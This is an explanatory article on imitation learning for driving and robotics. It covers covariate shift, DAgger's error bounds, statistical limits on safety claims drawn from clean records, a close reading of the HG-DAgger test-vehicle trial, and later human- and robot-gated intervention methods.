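# Can imitation learning from human experts be made safe enough for real roads and robots? The problem of large-scale validation

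## How machines learn from human experts, and what counts as evidence of safety

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to make decisions by copying a teacher, usually a person. Engineers like it because people can demonstrate many skills that nobody can write down as rules. For example, a computer can record an ordinary driver steering through a wet bend at dusk, but a programmer would need a long time to spell out every judgement the driver makes. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a car, a walking robot and a small aircraft flying between tree trunks as cases where the approach has worked.

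The computer learns a policy, which is a function that takes in what the vehicle or robot observes and outputs its next action. The teacher is called the expert, and the policy in training is called the novice. Deciding whether to trust a policy on a public road with no person ready to take over requires a different kind of evidence from showing that it usually works.

### Behavioural cloning and the drifting car

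The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. To train a lane-keeping system, for example, a person drives for some hours while a camera films the road and a computer stores each frame with the steering angle at that instant. Engineers then feed the frames to a neural network, compare its output with the driver's steering angle, and adjust the network's parameters until the average difference is small. This is the same supervised learning used to train programs that label photographs, with steering angles in place of labels.

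Imitation learning for driving goes back to the late 1980s. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a converted van with a neural network that took 30-by-32-pixel images as input. The network needed about five minutes of a person's driving, at roughly 4 miles per hour, before it could follow the road by itself at up to 20 miles per hour. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA used the same method with a far larger network and about 72 hours of recorded driving.

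Both projects had to deal with the same flaw in their training data. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car that has wandered half a metre to the right and needs to come back. If the network steers slightly too far to the right, the next frame shows the road from an angle that is rare in the training data. The network's output is less reliable there, so its next error tends to be larger and to move the car further out, where the view is even rarer in the data. Bojarski and colleagues warned that without examples of recovery, the car slowly drifts off the road.

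Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the policy's own actions lead it into situations that differ from those in the training data. More data of the same kind does not fix it. Bagnell gives the example of a racing game in which a simple predictor matched the human's steering well on the training data and nearly as well on held-out recordings, the usual test in machine learning. It still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data got rid of the failures, because one good lap looks much like another.

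Both driving projects addressed the problem with artificial data. Pomerleau's software made 14 extra copies of each image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, and labelled each copy with the steering direction that would bring the van back into line. The NVIDIA team used side-mounted cameras and image transformations for the same purpose. This works because the correct steering for a car that is crooked in its lane can be calculated from geometry. No such formula exists for a car that has edged into a junction while other drivers are reacting to it. The problem persists in recent models. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, notes that cloned policies compound their errors once they leave the states the human driver visited, and that most further training of such models still uses logged states.

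### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let a task consist of T decisions, let each decision cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and let ε be the probability that the novice departs from the expert's choice in a situation of the kind the expert meets. Write J for the expected total cost of a run. Then

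J(novice) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The novice has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε. In the worst case, that mistake puts it in situations it wasn't trained on, and it gets every remaining decision wrong, up to T of them. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ε × T.

I chose these figures only to illustrate why the square matters. A car that makes ten steering decisions a second makes 1,000 in a 100-second drive.

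Suppose the error rate ε is one in 10,000 and a drive involves 1,000 decisions. If mistakes were independent, as they are when a program labels unrelated photographs, the car would make an average of 0.1 wrong decisions per drive. The upper bound for cloning is 100. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

This is a worst-case limit rather than a prediction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that a problem with only three states can reach it, but many real tasks stay below it. Bagnell suggests reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can keep causing others, which may be short on a wide, empty road.

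### DAgger

When the novice meets situations the expert never demonstrated, the obvious remedy is to let the novice get into those situations and have the expert label them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It is the founding method of interactive imitation learning, in which the expert keeps supplying labels or corrections while the novice acts. DAgger works as follows.

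1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording, exactly as in cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes and all, while a computer records every situation it gets into.
3. For each of those situations the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken. The label goes into the data set; the vehicle does not carry it out.
4. The engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
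5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert may share the driving with the novice, because early novices drive so poorly that they spend their time in situations no later policy will meet. At each moment, the expert has control with probability β and the novice with probability 1 − β. This is the simplest example of gating, the rule that decides who is in control. In the first round β is 1, and after that it can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each round (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on). The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero, which rules out keeping β at 1, where DAgger is the same as cloning.

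In return, Ross and colleagues could prove a better bound. The total cost of one of the policies trained along the way exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, which grows with T rather than T². ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations that the novices reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

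The size of the improvement depends on u. If a good driver could be back in the lane within a second or two, u is small and the improvement is real. If the wrong action cannot be undone, as when a car has pulled out in front of a lorry, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the mistakes that matter most to safety. The proof also assumes that some policy of the chosen type can do well on the pooled data, that there are enough rounds, and that the learning method is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Bagnell concedes that formal results exist only for fairly simple learners such as linear predictors, though he reports that the approach works well beyond them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without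 additional assumptions no algorithm can escape the quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert at any time.

The gain can be large. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, and collected one lap of data per round. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off, while the cloned policy did not improve with more expert laps. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned character often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. The iterative methods learned to get free because their training data included situations where they had got stuck.

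DAgger collects data while a partly trained system has some or all of the control. This is riskier in a real car than in a racing game, where a kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle. Random switching between the system and a human driver can also feel to the driver like lag in the steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over.

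### Good on average, and safe

The bounds above concern expected cost, which is an average. Harm on the road comes from rare events, and a system can have an excellent average even when its behaviour in those events has hardly been tested. Bojarski and colleagues report that on a typical drive in New Jersey, the NVIDIA car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. In their simulator, they counted six seconds for every human intervention. At that rate, 98% corresponds to twelve interventions an hour. The percentage is also the same whether the driver corrected a drift towards a painted line or a swerve towards oncoming traffic.

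A safety claim therefore needs its own rate of harmful events per mile, per hour or per trial. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), likewise separates safety, defined as keeping risks within stated limits, from robust task performance. It distinguishes both from autonomy, the extent to which the robot manages without human help.

How evaluators obtain their figures matters just as much. In open-loop evaluation, they replay a recorded drive and measure how far the policy's proposed action at each moment differs from what the human did. The proposed actions don't move the car, so the next frame is always the one the human's driving produced. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions do move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the policy has to deal with the results. Open-loop tests are cheap to run and repeatable, but *Post-Training in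 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. They therefore miss covariate shift, the central weakness of cloning.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks for simulated city driving and compared each one's prediction error with how well it drove. The two were only weakly related, and networks with identical error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. One reason is that small errors alternating between left and right leave the car wobbling around the correct path, while errors of the same size that all point left can steer it into a wall.

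Newer open-loop metrics predict driving performance better than older ones, but still imperfectly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving score across seven methods; the method with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. An open-loop score that also checks for collisions and progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but this was across only eight methods, and one system that ranked third on it ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. Closed-loop results also have weaknesses. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they depend on the simulator's dynamics and on details of the controller. A clean run in simulation is better evidence than a close match to a recording, but it doesn't show that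 the system would do the same on a road.

### What a clean record is worth

If a system has run on real roads or in a real workshop without a bad event, that limits how high the rate of such events can plausibly be, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The limit depends on the exposure, meaning the amount of driving or the number of trials observed.

Let the true rate of harmful events be r per mile and the exposure be x miles. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none at all is

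P(no events) = exp(−r × x).

A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−r × x) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives r × x = 2.996, and so

r ≈ 3 / x.

This is the zero-event bound, the highest rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with observing no events. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

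The calculation for trials is almost the same. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 again gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n once n is above 30 or so. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide from drug research, likewise uses a binomial calculation when the denominator is a number of patients and a Poisson calculation when it is time under exposure. If a robot arm puts away 100 glasses and breaks none, the bound is 3%. On this evidence, the arm could still break 30 glasses a day in a kitchen that handles 1,000.

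Besides the drive with 98% autonomy, the NVIDIA car covered 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided motorway, with no interventions. The upper bound is 3/10, or 0.3 interventions per mile, so the run is compatible with a system that needs an intervention every three and a third miles on average.

The same calculation in reverse gives the mileage needed to support a claim. To show with a crash-free record that a certain kind of crash happens less than once in a million miles, a fleet needs to drive three million miles. A system whose true rate was exactly one in a million would drive that far without a crash only 5% of the time, so it would have to be considerably safer than the target to have a fair chance of showing this. A single crash in those three million miles would raise the bound from 3/x to about 4.7/x. RAND's mileage calculation for driverless cars, discussed alongside Waymo's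 record, builds on this arithmetic.

The formula holds only under three assumptions, all of which imitation learning strains. The first is that the system is fixed. Every round of retraining produces a new policy, and miles driven by the old one are evidence about the new one only if someone can show that the change did not matter. The second is that events are independent. A hundred trials with the same glass on the same shelf are closer to one trial repeated than to a hundred separate tests, and a single software fault can cause a cluster of crashes. The third is that the test conditions represent the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is meant to work. Miles on a dry motorway, for example, are not evidence about a city street in snow. Covariate shift makes this assumption especially fragile, because a cloned policy can be reliable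 in familiar conditions and fail abruptly just outside them.

Evidence of safety also depends on how well a trial can detect harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Trials of cars and robots are harder to interpret because a person usually stands by to prevent harm. A thousand miles without a crash, with an alert driver behind the wheel, measures the safety of the policy and the driver together. If that driver averted nine crashes out of every ten, the policy alone would crash ten times as often as the record suggests. Takeovers provide some of the missing information, but a takeover shows only that the driver was worried, and someone still has to work out what the car would have done next.

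So two questions apply to every trial and every fleet: how large was the exposure, and who was there to prevent harm?

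## The HG-DAgger trial on a test vehicle

In 2018, Kelly and three colleagues at Stanford University tested a variant of DAgger on a real car. They called it HG-DAgger, for "human-gated", because the human expert decides when the novice drives. They compared it with DAgger and behavioural cloning, first in simulation and then on the car, and gave each method nearly the same number of expert labels. The trial is small enough that a reader can check most of the statistics by hand.

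### What random switching does to a driver

At every time step, DAgger makes a weighted random choice between giving control to the human and giving it to the novice, and it records the human's action as the correct one either way. Suppose a driver sees the car heading for a parked van and steers gently to the left. If the novice has control for the next few steps, the car carries straight on and the steering feels slow to respond, so the driver naturally turns the wheel further. When control comes back, the car lurches to the left and the driver has to correct to the right. The training data now contain an unnecessary hard left and hard right, both labelled as expert driving.

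Kelly and colleagues call this perceived actuator lag. They point out that people are sensitive to small delays and gradually change how they drive to compensate, so the novice may learn habits the expert would never show in an ordinary car. The switching can also be dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable can become unstable when control passes back and forth between them. Aviation has a related problem called pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's overcorrections keep the aircraft swinging.

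Changing β, the probability that the expert has control, reduces one problem but worsens another. When β is high, the driver can feel how the car responds, but the novice seldom reaches situations bad enough to learn from. The human's actions never reach the car if β is zero. Finding a good value in between would take repeated trials on a real vehicle, and the choice of value also affects how risky the training is.

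There is decent evidence that people label badly when they can't feel the result of their actions. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to train a small drone to fly between trees. The drone followed its own policy while a pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on it. The pilot tended to turn too sharply because they had no feedback on the size of the turn, and was often late because they had to react to whatever the drone did next. The team eventually drew a line on the screen to show where the joystick command would have taken the drone, and let the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of its original speed.

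Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured the effect with ten students who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. When the students steered the arm themselves for all 60 demonstrations, the resulting policies succeeded about 60% of the time. When they steered for 20 and labelled video of the robot's own attempts for the other 40, the policies succeeded about 40% of the time. Five of the students later tried to reproduce their own steering in the labelling program. Their labels had a correlation with their steering of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

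In both experiments, people labelled actions while they had no control, so neither tests random switching. The evidence on switching is weaker. In Kelly and colleagues' simulations, the policies trained with DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the novice's share of the driving grew. β was 0.85 in the first round and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round the human had control about 44% of the time. Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that perceived lag had spoiled the labels. Another possible explanation, which Laskey and colleagues raise for their own result, is that a novice with more control gets into stranger situations, where the right action is harder to learn.

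### How HG-DAgger works

Training begins with a cloned policy. In each later run, the novice starts in control and the human watches. When the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take over, steer it back to safety and return control. The computer records the human's actions only during these recoveries. Retraining at the end of each round works as in DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues write P for the permitted set, meaning the states that the human considers safe. For a state x, let g(x) be 0 if x is in P and 1 if it is not. The action the car carries out is then

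g(x) × (expert's action) + (1 − g(x)) × (novice's action).

Nobody ever writes P down. It exists only in the driver's judgement, and a more nervous driver would produce a different training set.

With HG-DAgger, the wheel responds normally whenever the human is holding it, and the recordings show a competent driver getting out of trouble, which cloning lacks. The drawback is that any error the human fails to notice is missing from the data. DAgger would label that error because it collects the expert's action for every state the car visits.

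Robot researchers still use HG-DAgger, with some changes to what they record. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a 2026 study of up to 96 robots, uses it to prepare policies but discards the first few labels of each takeover, because operators may hesitate or make abrupt adjustments even when they have uninterrupted control. HG-DAgger's rule of recording only recoveries may also discard useful data. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), robots learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket. After two rounds of correction, policies trained on whole corrected runs got 79.77% of the way through the tasks on average, against 69.77% for policies trained on the takeovers alone. Two handling tasks can't show whether the same is true for cars, but the gap is large enough to make the rule worth testing.

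### Measuring doubt

HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal for use after training, when the expert is no longer present. The novice is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained for the same task whose outputs are combined. The networks tend to disagree more where training data are scarce, so Kelly and colleagues use the amount of disagreement as a stand-in for risk. They took this measure from EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that lets the novice act only while the disagreement is small.

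In the driving task each network outputs a steering angle and a speed. Let v₁ be the variance of the steering angles across the ensemble and v₂ the variance of the speeds. These are the entries on the diagonal of the covariance matrix of the outputs, and doubt is the length of the vector they form:

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²).

If v₁ is 0.3 and v₂ is 0.4, for example, doubt is 0.5. If all the networks produce the same output, doubt is zero, even if that output is wrong. The measure detects unfamiliarity. Kelly and colleagues argue that unfamiliar states are also likely to be dangerous, since a good driver avoids danger and so leaves few recordings of it.

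EnsembleDAgger came with no method for choosing a threshold for the novice's doubt. HG-DAgger learns one from the takeovers. Each time the human takes control, the computer logs the novice's doubt. The threshold, written τ, is the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the later entries come from policies that resemble the finished one. When doubt rises above τ in service, the policy is meant to hand over to a more cautious controller.

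Because τ is the mean doubt at those takeovers, doubt was below τ at some of them unless it was identical at all of them. If the values are spread evenly around the mean, an alarm set at τ would not have sounded at about half of the takeovers.

### The course

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. In training the obstacles stood 30 metres apart, give or take 5, each in a randomly chosen lane. Lanes were 3 metres wide and the cars 4 metres long. Instead of a camera image, the novice received seven numbers: its distance from the median, its heading, its speed, its distances to the two edges of its lane, and its distances to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. This makes the task much easier than ordinary driving, where working out what is on the road is a large part of the problem.

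All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels. Each then trained for five more rounds, with about 2,000 new labels per round. HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because the novice drove well enough that the human had little to correct.

An expert using DAgger supplies a label at every time step, while HG-DAgger records nothing as long as the novice drives well. Collecting 2,000 labels with HG-DAgger therefore takes more driving, with an expert watching throughout. Kelly and colleagues' claim that HG-DAgger learns more efficiently is about efficiency per label, so we can infer little from it about how many hours an expert has to spend in the car.

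The real vehicle was an MG-GS, a sport utility vehicle supplied by the Chinese carmaker SAIC, with lidar and precise positioning. The road and the obstacle cars were simulated. A safety driver monitored the car throughout training and testing. A second person, the expert, watched the simulated road and used an extra steering wheel and set of pedals. For HG-DAgger, the expert took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button.

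The obstacles were simulated cars, so a collision would harm nobody, and the researchers could let the policy make mistakes and count them.

### Results in simulation

Kelly and colleagues tested each method in simulation after every round, on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. A road departure meant the car's centre of mass left the road while the novice was driving.

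They then tested the doubt threshold τ by starting the HG-DAgger policy in states with doubt below τ and in states with doubt above it. From the low-doubt starts, the policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. From the high-doubt starts, it had 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures per kilometre. These departures also lasted longer, averaging 3.7 seconds compared with 1.6.

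So the measure does carry information about risk, but how much is harder to judge, because the range of possible starting positions was 12 metres wide and the road only 6. Some of the high-doubt starts may already have been off the road, where a bad run is easy to predict. Even in the low-doubt states, where the method rates the policy as safe, the collision rate was 0.6 per kilometre, which means hitting a stationary car about once every 1.6 kilometres.

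The researchers compared the doubt of a policy trained on the real car with a map of the course, using 40 random layouts to check whether doubt was below the learned threshold τ over empty road and above it over obstacles and off-road areas. The threshold came close to the best possible value on every measure they tried. But they concede that empty road only approximates safety, since a car on empty road may already be unable to avoid a crash.

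### Results on the car

The vehicle test used five fixed obstacle layouts. The published totals cover the first 5,000 samples. Kelly and colleagues give both counts and rates per metre, so dividing the count by the rate gives the distance driven for the two methods that had any events.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance implied by the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 1,028 m |
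| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 980 m |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | cannot be calculated |

Kelly and colleagues do not separately report how far HG-DAgger drove, and the distance can't be calculated from its event rates, which are zero because it had no events. If the 5,000 samples apply to each method, as the other two distances suggest, HG-DAgger also drove about a kilometre unless its speed was very different. At the 4 to 5 metres per second used to start the simulated runs, a kilometre takes about four minutes.

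Kelly and colleagues also compared the distribution of each policy's steering angles with the human's. HG-DAgger's distribution was 21.1% closer to the human's than DAgger's was. This is weak evidence of good driving because the comparison ignores when each angle occurred. A car could match the human's mix of left and right turns while making them in the wrong places.

### What a kilometre can support

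The trial was too short to support the absolute claim that HG-DAgger produced a safe driver. With no collisions in about 1 kilometre, the zero-event bound is about 3 collisions per kilometre, so the trial can't exclude a policy three times as collision-prone as DAgger appeared to be. A policy that still collided regularly, at the simulated low-doubt rate of 0.6 collisions per kilometre, would complete a kilometre without a collision 54% of the time.

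Comparing the methods requires a different calculation, which *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) sets out. If two systems have the same underlying event rate and together produce n events, the number from one system follows a binomial distribution. The probability that each event comes from that system equals its share of the total exposure, which is one half when both systems have equal exposure.

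Cloning had one collision and HG-DAgger had none. Even if the two methods were equally safe, a single collision would happen under cloning half the time, so this difference is weak evidence that HG-DAgger is safer. The same is true of the comparison with DAgger, which also had one collision.

The six departures look more impressive. If cloning and HG-DAgger were equally likely to leave the road, the chance that all six would happen under cloning is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This figure is one-sided and assumes that the departures were independent. With six departures on five layouts, at least one layout had more than one. The cloned policy may have had trouble with a particular arrangement of obstacles and left the road there repeatedly, in which case the six departures would amount to one or two separate failures.

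Counting layouts gives a safer comparison. If cloning left the road on all five and HG-DAgger on none, the chance of that result if the two methods performed equally well is (1/2)⁵, about 3%. If cloning's departures all came from two layouts, the chance is 25%. Picking out the departures also introduces some selection, because this is the most lopsided of the six pairwise comparisons that three methods and two kinds of event allow.

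Even taken at face value, the departures mostly support what DAgger's inventors had already argued, that a novice should learn from the situations it gets itself into. DAgger did much better than cloning on this measure too, with one departure against six. HG-DAgger replaces DAgger's coin toss with a human's decision, and the only evidence from the car that this helps is one collision and one departure, both under DAgger. If the two events were independent and equally likely under either method, both would happen under DAgger a quarter of the time. Each method also has only one set of results, so nobody can tell how much of any difference came from the method and how much from luck in training.

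Kelly and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the small amount of vehicle data limits the statistical significance of the results, which suggest only that HG-DAgger could be "a good candidate for further real-world evaluation". In the abstract they are less careful, and report better performance than both rival methods on a simulated and a real driving task.

A firmer comparison would not have needed much more driving. If DAgger really collided about once per kilometre and HG-DAgger almost never did, 10 kilometres for each would very probably have shown the difference. That is about 40 minutes at the speeds above, and simulated obstacles can be rearranged for every run so that no layout counts twice. Showing that the car was safe in absolute terms would take far more driving.

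### Who kept the car safe

During training, safety depended on how quickly the human expert reacted, because HG-DAgger has no automatic limit on what the novice may do before someone takes over. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues exclude domains where the expert cannot identify and react to danger quickly. On their course, the obstacles were parked cars 30 metres apart and the test vehicle drove at 4 to 5 metres per second, so the expert had at least six seconds between one car and the next. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the expert would have one second.

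The expert's job also gets harder to do well as the novice improves, because the expert has less to do. HG-DAgger's short last round is a sign of progress, but it also means the expert spent more of the time waiting for something to go wrong. How well people stay alert while waiting like this matters a great deal for Tesla's supervised cars.

After training, the expert no longer protects the system, which consists of the policy and the doubt alarm. The policy drove the test vehicle for about a kilometre. The researchers checked the alarm against maps and simulated starts, but they did not let it take control from the policy on the car, and they list automatic switching as future work. The policy also never had to deal with anything that moved, because the researchers stopped the test when pedestrians or other vehicles came into the test area.

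## Later methods of learning from takeovers, and why they cannot be ranked

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the novice whenever it drives, and it discards all data from when the novice is in control. Most later methods try to reduce one of these drawbacks. In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to ask for help, so the person can do other work until then. In human-gated methods, the person still decides when to take over, and the aim is to learn more from each session.

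### Robots that ask for help

SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2017) lets the novice act as long as its proposed action is close enough to the expert's. Since this means knowing what the expert would do while the expert isn't driving, SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the novice will stray. Training that network requires an expert who can supply the right action for any situation on demand. People usually can't do this, though a program can, so Ablett, Marić and Kelly ruled SafeDAgger out for their work with human teachers in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020).

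Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added the condition that the novice's doubt, the measure that HG-DAgger borrowed, must also be low. They showed why this was needed on a simulated pendulum, where early in training the novice's output matched the expert's by chance in scattered states, some of them dangerous, and the closeness rule gave the novice control there. The doubt rule kept the novice near states it had been trained on. But it uses unfamiliarity as a stand-in for danger, and Menda and colleagues concede that this fails at "bottlenecks", where even a good expert must often pass close to danger. For example, squeezing past an oncoming bus in a narrow street can be both familiar and risky.

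Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, dealt with bottlenecks by estimating novelty and risk separately. Novelty is the variance of an ensemble's outputs, averaged over the components of the action. Risk comes from another network, which estimates Q, the discounted probability that the robot will finish the task if left alone. Engineers train it on recorded steps so that, as nearly as possible,

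Q(now) = 1 if the task is complete, and otherwise γ × Q(next step),

risk = 1 − Q,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot is certain to succeed in 50 more steps. Q is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the risk is 0.39. So risk rises with distance from the finish as well as with the chance of failure. It also has no term for damage: a robot that always finishes the job but knocks over a glass on the way would have a low risk.

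The robot hands over control when either novelty or risk exceeds its own threshold. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to what the human is doing and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds makes interventions longer and stops control from switching rapidly back and forth. After each episode, the policy trains on the steps where the human was in control.

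The software sets the thresholds automatically from a budget the user chooses, for example that the robot should ask for help in 1% of time steps. It puts each handover threshold at the value that 99% of previously visited states fall below, and uses the median risk as the threshold for the robot to take control back. This is convenient, but the thresholds are relative to the robot's own history, so the worst 1% of states will trigger a request for help however good or bad the policy is.

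In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticize such methods for continuing to ask for help in situations the novice has already mastered. Their method, AIM, trains a network to predict whether a human would step in. In each state where the human has acted, the human's action gets the label −1, and the novice's action gets +1 if it differs from the human's by more than a threshold. Training also passes these values back to earlier states, so the novice can ask for help before it makes the mistake. As the novice comes to act like the human, fewer of its actions get +1, and it should ask less often.

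Robot-gated methods suit robots that can wait. Ablett and colleagues' system halts the robot and asks the human whether the robot is about to fail, and they say this works only for tasks with slow motion. When one person supervised three simulated robots in Hoque and colleagues' experiment, the average idle time under ThriftyDAgger was about 26 time steps. Unlike a gripper holding a ring, a car in traffic can't pause that long while it waits for a busy supervisor.

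### Learning from when people step in

A 2025 survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, points out that a robot trained on HG-DAgger's recordings learns to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. Intervention Weighted Regression, a successor from 2020, keeps all the data and trains on equal numbers of samples from when the human was in control and when the robot was. Sirius, from 2023, sorts the data into more categories and gives each its own weight, according to *Easy-IIL* (2026). Both methods use the robot's own actions as training targets wherever the human did not intervene.

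*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaced these weights with a model of why people intervene. In this model, the human compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and takes over if their own action is better by enough to justify the effort. The human has to decide before seeing the robot's action, as a person beside a real robot does.

Let π_h(a) be the probability that the human would choose action a in the current state. Let π̂ be the human's mental model, meaning the probabilities they assign to the robot's possible actions. If the human's preferred action is a, then

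P(takeover) = Φ(average of [ln π_h(a) − ln π_h(a′)] − c),

where the average is over the actions a′ that the human expects from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The difference in logarithms stands in for the difference in value between the two actions. Korkmaz and Bıyık can make this substitution because they assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The robot therefore needs no separate reward function.

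Suppose a person would brake with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1, and is sure that the robot will carry on. The difference in logarithms is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. Averaged over both actions the person might prefer, the chance of a takeover is about 81% when c is 1. If c is 3, because the controls are awkward to reach, the chance drops to 19%. If c is 1 but the person expects the robot to brake, the chance is 14%.

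One network learns π_h and becomes the robot's policy, and another learns the mental model. Half of the training objective scores how well the networks predict when the human took over, and the other half scores how well the policy predicts what the human then did. Steps without a takeover therefore count too, because they suggest that the robot's expected action was good enough. After training, the engineers keep only the policy.

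These methods are weak when the human isn't paying attention. If the supervisor fails to notice an error, HG-DAgger merely learns nothing from it, but Intervention Weighted Regression would train the robot to repeat it, and MILE would treat the lack of intervention as a sign that nothing was badly wrong. MILE's c accounts for reluctance to intervene but not for inattention. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that their model assumes people predict the robot accurately, and that it considers only the current state, whereas people may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before they take over. *Easy-IIL* adds that MILE needs a lot of intervention data to train the mental model, although Korkmaz and Bıyık present it as needing only a handful of interventions.

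### What the trials measured

| Study | Tasks | Compared with | Who took over | Real-world runs | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues on HG-DAgger | Weaving between parked cars | Cloning, DAgger | One human expert | Roughly 1 km per method on a car | Collisions, road departures, similarity of steering |
| Menda and colleagues on EnsembleDAgger | Simulated pendulum and running robot | SafeDAgger's closeness rule | A control formula; a trained network | None | Task score; failure rate on the pendulum |
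| Hoque and colleagues on ThriftyDAgger | Threading a ring over a peg (simulated); routing a cable | Cloning, HG-DAgger, SafeDAgger and a successor | A human supervisor; ten people in a simulated three-robot study | 15 unaided test runs per method on a surgical robot | Success, interventions, human actions |
| Cai and colleagues on AIM | Simulated driving; a grid maze | Cloning, HG-DAgger, EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and one other | A trained network | None | Success, route completion, expert steps; a safety cost in the driving task |
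| Korkmaz and Bıyık on MILE | Moon lander and three arm tasks (simulated); fitting a block through a hole | HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius and others | Simulated humans; one human on the real arm; ten people in a prediction study | 18 training runs per method on an arm | Success or task reward; accuracy in predicting takeovers |

Most of the later studies compare their methods with HG-DAgger, but the size of the improvement over it can't be used to rank them, because results vary too much between tasks. HG-DAgger's success rate was 57% at threading the ring, 61% in Cai and colleagues' driving task and 20% in their maze. ThriftyDAgger's was 16 percentage points higher on the ring, 3 lower in the driving task and 22 higher in the maze. The driving difference is probably noise, since the spread between training runs was 7 points for HG-DAgger and 3 for ThriftyDAgger. Even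 so, nobody could predict from the ring task how the two would compare in a car.

The studies also differ in how much weight they give to an expert's time. In the ring task, each method had 10,000 time steps to learn in. Humans supplied an average of 43.6 actions per successful training episode with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20.3 with HG-DAgger. Both policies learn only from human actions, so ThriftyDAgger's extra 16 points may come partly from having about twice as many.

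Hoque and colleagues define the human's burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of interventions, L is the delay from switching control, counted in time steps, and I is the number of actions per intervention. Their averages for the ring task give a burden of 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden is therefore lower only if the delay from each switch is more than about 38 time steps, in episodes that last at most 175. But the formula ignores the time a person spends watching the robot with HG-DAgger, which robot-gating is supposed to remove.

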